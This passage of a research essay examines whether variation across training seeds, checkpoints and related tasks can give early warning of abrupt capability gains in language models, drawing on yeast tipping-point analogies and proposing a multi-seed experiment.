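Average scores differ little between seeds, but scores on single tests can differ more. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), three runs of a 3-billion-parameter model averaged 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 percent across a set of tasks, but were up to 1.6 points apart on a grammar test. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports large differences on several benchmarks among eight runs of a 1.3-billion-parameter model, even when only the starting parameters varied.

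In *PolyPythias*, Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) assembled ten training runs at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Accuracy was generally consistent across seeds. The models stopped answering at random after about 1,000 of the 143,000 training steps, at about the stage when induction heads form. Agreement between seeds (where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) peaked at about 0.7 around this step and fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000. The runs were therefore most alike at the change and drifted apart afterwards, whereas widening fluctuations before a jump would have made them less alike as it approached. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect that all the runs had at first settled on the same wrong default answer.

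Two of the 410-million-parameter runs later got suddenly worse, which resembles a yeast collapse more than a gain in ability does. Their parameter statistics diverged from those of the other eight runs long before their scores fell. A regression on these statistics explained 99 percent of the variation in final accuracy, but it fitted about five adjustable numbers to ten runs, two of them extreme. To predict reliably from only the earlier part of each run, van der Wal and colleagues needed at least the first 120,000 steps, or 84 percent of the training.

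In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) came close to testing whether training runs with different random seeds can replace a time series. They trained 20 models with 1 billion parameters, varying the starting parameters in ten and the data order in the other ten. For each benchmark, they compared the spread of scores across runs with the fluctuations in a single run's score over its last checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training). Benchmarks whose scores varied more across runs also fluctuated more over time, with an R² of 0.82 for starting parameters and 0.86 for data order (1 would be a perfect linear relation).

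That is encouraging, but the two kinds of noise can rise together without being equal. A benchmark with few questions would be noisy in both comparisons regardless of the model. The test also covered only the end of training, not the period before an abrupt gain.

### Two clusters around an abrupt gain

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained enough runs to see the whole distribution of scores near such gains.

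| Skill | Runs per setting | Scores across runs |
|---|---|---|
| Adding numbers longer than those in training | 200 | All fail at the smallest sizes, then two clusters appear abruptly |
| Counting for longer than in training | 250 | Two clusters at intermediate sizes, with no failing cluster at the largest |
| Turning statements into questions | 80 | One cluster near 70% with three layers, most runs at 100% and some at 0% with six |
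| Multiple-choice questions | 80 | Two clusters when 10% of the training data are such questions, one when more than 20% are |

The first three experiments trained small networks from scratch. The fourth used Qwen2.5, an existing language model with 0.5 billion parameters. Zhao and colleagues reset its last layers to random values and trained it further, so these runs shared most of their training history and are weaker evidence about full training.

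In the addition task, the second cluster, made up of successful runs, appeared when the networks reached three layers, or two attention heads (units that relate different parts of the text) per layer. After that, the share of successful runs grew gradually with size. The most common score still jumped from one cluster to the other once successes outnumbered failures. A developer who trained one model per size could therefore see a sudden breakthrough when only the probability of success had changed.

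The clusters are also evidence against part of Schaeffer and colleagues' objection that all-or-nothing scoring creates the jumps. Zhao and colleagues replaced accuracy with a continuous measure, the largest error on any token of the answer, and still found two clusters on the addition task. With Qwen2.5, a continuous measure revealed separate clusters of poor models that accuracy had grouped together. The distribution of the models' error on the training text had a single smooth peak, so ordinary variation in training does not explain the clusters.

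### Why clusters are not widening fluctuations

Suppose every failing run scores 0 and every successful run scores 90. The standard deviation across runs is 27 when a tenth succeed, 45 when half do, and 27 again when nine tenths do. It changes with the share of successful runs, even though scores don't vary within either group. Near a fold, by contrast, the spread widens around a single state. *Anticipating regime shifts in gene expression* (2015) draws a related distinction in a simulated gene that activates itself. The gene can change state because its current state is losing stability or because noise pushes it into the other state.

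Two clusters suggest that training has two stable outcomes and that the seed determines which one a run reaches, much as starting density determined whether a yeast culture survived. But even if a fold creates the successful state, failing runs need not slow down beforehand, because the successful state can appear without affecting the stability of the failing one. Similarly, when an experimenter lowers the dilution factor past the yeast's tipping point, survival becomes possible again, but nothing changes in a well that is already empty. Failing runs should slow down only near a second fold, where the failing state disappears, and by then many runs may already have the ability.

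For a dangerous ability, that warning could come too late. Rare successes would be an earlier sign, and using them requires no theory of slow recovery. If one run in ten succeeds, ten runs have a 65 percent chance of including at least one success, and 30 runs have a 96 percent chance. If one run in a hundred succeeds, reaching a 95 percent chance takes about 300 runs, which is feasible for the small networks but not for a frontier model.

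### Rising spread on a smooth curve

Even without clusters, an S-shaped curve inflates the spread of scores across seeds, as it does across different models. Let a run's score p follow a logistic curve in the logarithm of compute, x:

p = 1/(1 + e^(−4(x − m)))

Here m is the run's position, the log compute at which it scores 0.5. Suppose m varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.2, so that a typical lucky run behaves as if it had about 22 percent more compute. The slope of the curve is 4p(1 − p), which makes the spread in scores roughly

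0.2 × 4p(1 − p) = 0.8·p(1 − p)

A finite test also adds noise. If each of n answers is right with probability p, independently of the others, the measured score has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n).

| Average score | Spread from position | Noise of a 100-question test | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

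The spread grows about fivefold towards the middle of the curve, even though the curve has no tipping point. That estimate uses the slope, which is only an approximation. Averaging over the whole distribution of positions gives 0.05 and 0.18 at the first and third scores, still more than a threefold rise. In the yeast model, raising the return factor from 0.5 to 0.9 only doubles the standard deviation, so a curve with no tipping point can produce a stronger warning signal than real slowing down.

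On the log-odds scale, ln[p/(1 − p)], the spread from position is 0.8 at every score, but the test noise for 100 questions falls from 0.46 at a score of 0.05 to 0.20 at a score of 0.5. An analyst has to subtract this noise at each score, or it could hide a real rise in spread.

Larger tests reduce sampling error but not the differences between training runs. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated the same fine-tuning with different seeds and found that variation between runs was roughly twice the sampling error of its 1,000-question test.

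A continuous measure of error avoids right-or-wrong scoring and can vary little between seeds. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), the loss of a 300-million-parameter model had a standard deviation of only 0.008 across five runs. The standard deviation was almost as large when only the starting parameters or only the data order varied, although with five runs each estimate is uncertain by about a third.

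### Checkpoints and recovery during training

Training checkpoints form an actual time series of one model. Van der Wal and colleagues saved 154 per run. Only 11 of these came before step 1,000, at doubling intervals, so they are too sparse to show a change in autocorrelation before the models' first jump. From step 1,000 on, they saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, which is often enough to show a trend but may miss recoveries that take only a few hundred steps.

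Training is also far from steady, because the model keeps improving and developers usually reduce the learning rate, which sets the size of each parameter update, as training goes on. Smaller updates slow every recovery, whether or not a tipping point is near. Repeated runs help correct for the model's improvement, because an analyst can subtract the average of all seeds at each checkpoint and study the remaining deviations. Correlating these deviations between successive checkpoints gives an autocorrelation without a sliding window. However, lasting differences between seeds would raise this autocorrelation, and with ten runs its error is about 0.3.

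Disturbing a model and watching it recover would be more direct. *New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks* (2025) slightly altered a network's parameters partway through training, then continued training the altered and unaltered copies with the same random noise. Early in training, small disturbances could lead to lasting differences, so recovery time can't be measured in that phase. After a certain point, small disturbances no longer had this effect.

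*First-Passage Approach to Optimizing Perturbations for Improved Training of Machine Learning Models* (2025) describes larger disturbances, such as resetting the 30 percent of parameters closest to zero, and reports how long the network then takes to reach a target accuracy. The work aims to speed up training, but it also shows that such measurements are practical.

*Glassy dynamics near the interpolation transition in deep recurrent networks* (2024) reports critical slowing down during learning as networks approach a known transition, the size at which they can only just fit their training data. Crossing that threshold does not necessarily give a network a new ability.

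The clearest measurements of slow recovery come from restricted Boltzmann machines, simple generative networks with one layer of units for the data and one hidden layer. They generate a sample by repeatedly updating their units at random until the units' statistics settle. Bachtis, Biroli and colleagues (2024), in *Cascade of phase transitions in the training of Energy-based models*, trained these networks on handwritten digits, faces and human genomes. As training strengthened the network's main pattern, the samples first spread out along it and then split into two groups.

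Let w be the strength of that pattern and w* its value at the split. Before the split, the theory gives

χ ≈ 4/(w*² − w²)

where χ, the susceptibility, is the variance of the samples along the pattern multiplied by the number of data units. For the digits, Bachtis and colleagues fitted w* = 4.45. By this formula, χ rises from 1.1 at w = 4.0 to 9.0 at w = 4.4. They estimated the variance from many independent sampling runs at one stage of training, so a snapshot of replicates did reveal an approaching transition. The time that samples took to settle also rose as predicted.

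This is the successful result closest to the yeast experiment, but the replicates were samples from one network whose parameters stayed fixed while the samples settled. The slowdown was in sampling, not in training's recovery from a disturbance. The split was also a continuous transition, although the networks could jump abruptly afterwards when the researchers biased them towards one group.

*Phase transition in large language models and the criticality of natural languages* (2024) similarly found that the statistics of generated text took longer to settle at intermediate settings of randomness in word choice. This effect began after roughly 100 training steps. Again, the slowing occurred while a fixed model generated text. None of these works measured how quickly a language model's training recovers from a small disturbance as an abrupt gain approaches.

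### Tasks as patches

Testing one model on many tasks takes much less compute than training many models. But tasks differ permanently in difficulty, and these differences alone make the spread of scores across tasks rise and fall as the model's capability grows. Suppose a model's scores on three tasks follow logistic curves of steepness 4, with difficulties of 1, 2 and 3. At a capability of 0, the model scores almost zero on all three, and the standard deviation of the scores is 1 percentage point. At a capability of 2, it scores 98, 50 and 2 percent, and the standard deviation is 48 percentage points.

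One model's scores on different tasks also depend on the same training run, so a hundred tasks on one model are more like a hundred readings from one culture than a hundred cultures. If a bad training run lowers all the scores together, subtracting their average removes most of the change, as it did for connected patches that drifted together.

Recovery length might still apply if damage to one task faded with distance across related ones. Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *RippleBench*, measured such a pattern after unlearning, a procedure meant to remove chosen knowledge from a trained model. They started with 584 topics related to biological weapons, ranked up to 1,000 Wikipedia articles by their similarity to each topic, and generated about 353,000 questions. For each distance x, they calculated

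R(x) = average of (accuracy before − accuracy after)

over the topics at that distance. They applied eight unlearning methods to one model, Llama3-8B-Instruct. Accuracy fell most near the unlearned topics and, for nearly all the methods, recovered with distance. Two of the methods caused steep losses at every distance.

Recovery length requires sites in a meaningful order, exchange between neighbours, and a steady boundary. R(x) looks like the density shortfall beside a bad yeast patch, and one could fit a length to it, but that length would be a recovery length only if those conditions held.

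Topics can be partly **ordered** by distance. People who compared a close topic with a distant one agreed with the ranking 85 to 97 percent of the time, but did no better than chance when both topics were distant. Individual ranks can be odd. The nearest neighbours of the herbicide Agent Orange included an album of that name and a food dye, and blood oranges ranked slightly further away. Rinberg and colleagues allow the distance from A to B to differ from the distance from B to A, which cannot happen along a row of wells. In *PrivUn* (2026), the side effects of unlearning personal data did not follow explicit links such as social networks, so obvious links may not show which topics are neighbours.

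**Exchange** between topics is missing. In the yeast, a loss reaches the third patch only through the second. Unlearning changes parameters that many topics share, so a distant topic can lose accuracy without the loss passing through the topics in between. R(x) therefore measures how much topics overlap in the model, rather than a balance between spreading and recovery.

**A steady boundary** is missing too. Heavy daily dilution kept the bad yeast patch bad while its neighbours regrew. After unlearning stops, however, the parameters stay fixed and nothing regrows. The profile also kept changing during unlearning. One method lowered accuracy steadily, while another caused a sharp drop followed by a partial recovery.

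Rinberg and colleagues also found that the shape of R(x) depended mainly on the unlearning method and hardly on the model. One method gave nearly the same curve on four models. A warning signal would need the opposite pattern, because recovery length is useful only if it changes with the condition of the system. The four models may have been equally far from any jump, so the result does not rule out a signal, but it does not support one either.

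A closer analogue would continue training on general text while repeatedly suppressing one topic. The model could then relearn related knowledge as the suppression eroded it, and the profile might stabilise. But the damage would still spread through shared parameters, and an experimenter would have to show that how far it spread depended on how quickly the model relearned that knowledge.

### A possible experiment

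Repeated runs with different random seeds are a better starting point than neighbouring tasks. The counting networks suit a test because the cluster of failing runs disappears in the largest networks, and each run takes at most two hours on one graphics processor. Adding a whole layer is too large a step, since all runs failed with one layer and, in one series, only about a quarter failed with two. The experimenters would have to vary the width of the layers in small steps instead. In four-layer networks, average accuracy first fell and then rose with width, so a pilot study should find a range of widths over which failures steadily decline to zero.

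If the failing state ends in a fold, the recovery time of failing runs should grow as the inverse square root of the distance to the fold. The failure rates below are only illustrative.

| Share of the way to the width where failures vanish | Runs that fail | Seeds needed for 100 failures | Predicted recovery time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (baseline) | 100% | 100 | 1 |
| One half | 50% | 200 | 1.4 |
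| Three quarters | 25% | 400 | 2 |
| Nine tenths | 10% | 1,000 | 3.2 |

That comes to about 1,700 runs, or at most 3,400 hours of computing, plus the pilot and the recovery tests. The runs must use new seeds, so that the outcomes used to locate the endpoint are not also used to measure the signal. The baseline has to be the group of narrowest networks rather than each run's own earlier state, because the same seed produces unrelated starting parameters at different sizes.

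To measure recovery, the experimenters would copy each failing run once it had settled, slightly change the copy's parameters, and continue training both on the same data at a constant learning rate. The recovery time is how long the difference between their outputs takes to shrink by 63 percent. Outputs are a better measure than parameters because many parameter settings can produce the same behaviour.

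They should also measure the spread among failing runs, using a continuous error. Leaving out the successful runs reduces that spread, so recovery time is the stronger test. They must include every run that is failing at the time, even if it later succeeds, because selecting runs by their outcome can create a false signal. *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (2012) shows this for systems that change state by chance.

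As a control, the same measurements should also cover a skill that improves smoothly over the same widths and whose scores form a single cluster at each width. If recovery slows for that skill too, the cause is probably network size or the training method rather than an approaching jump.

The pilot may place the endpoint too early, because a failing state that few runs reach can persist unnoticed. Even if the widest group were only three quarters of the way to the true endpoint, its recovery time should be twice the baseline. A recovery time below 1.5 times the baseline in that group, or an equal rise in the control, would count against the idea that slow recovery warns of failing runs.
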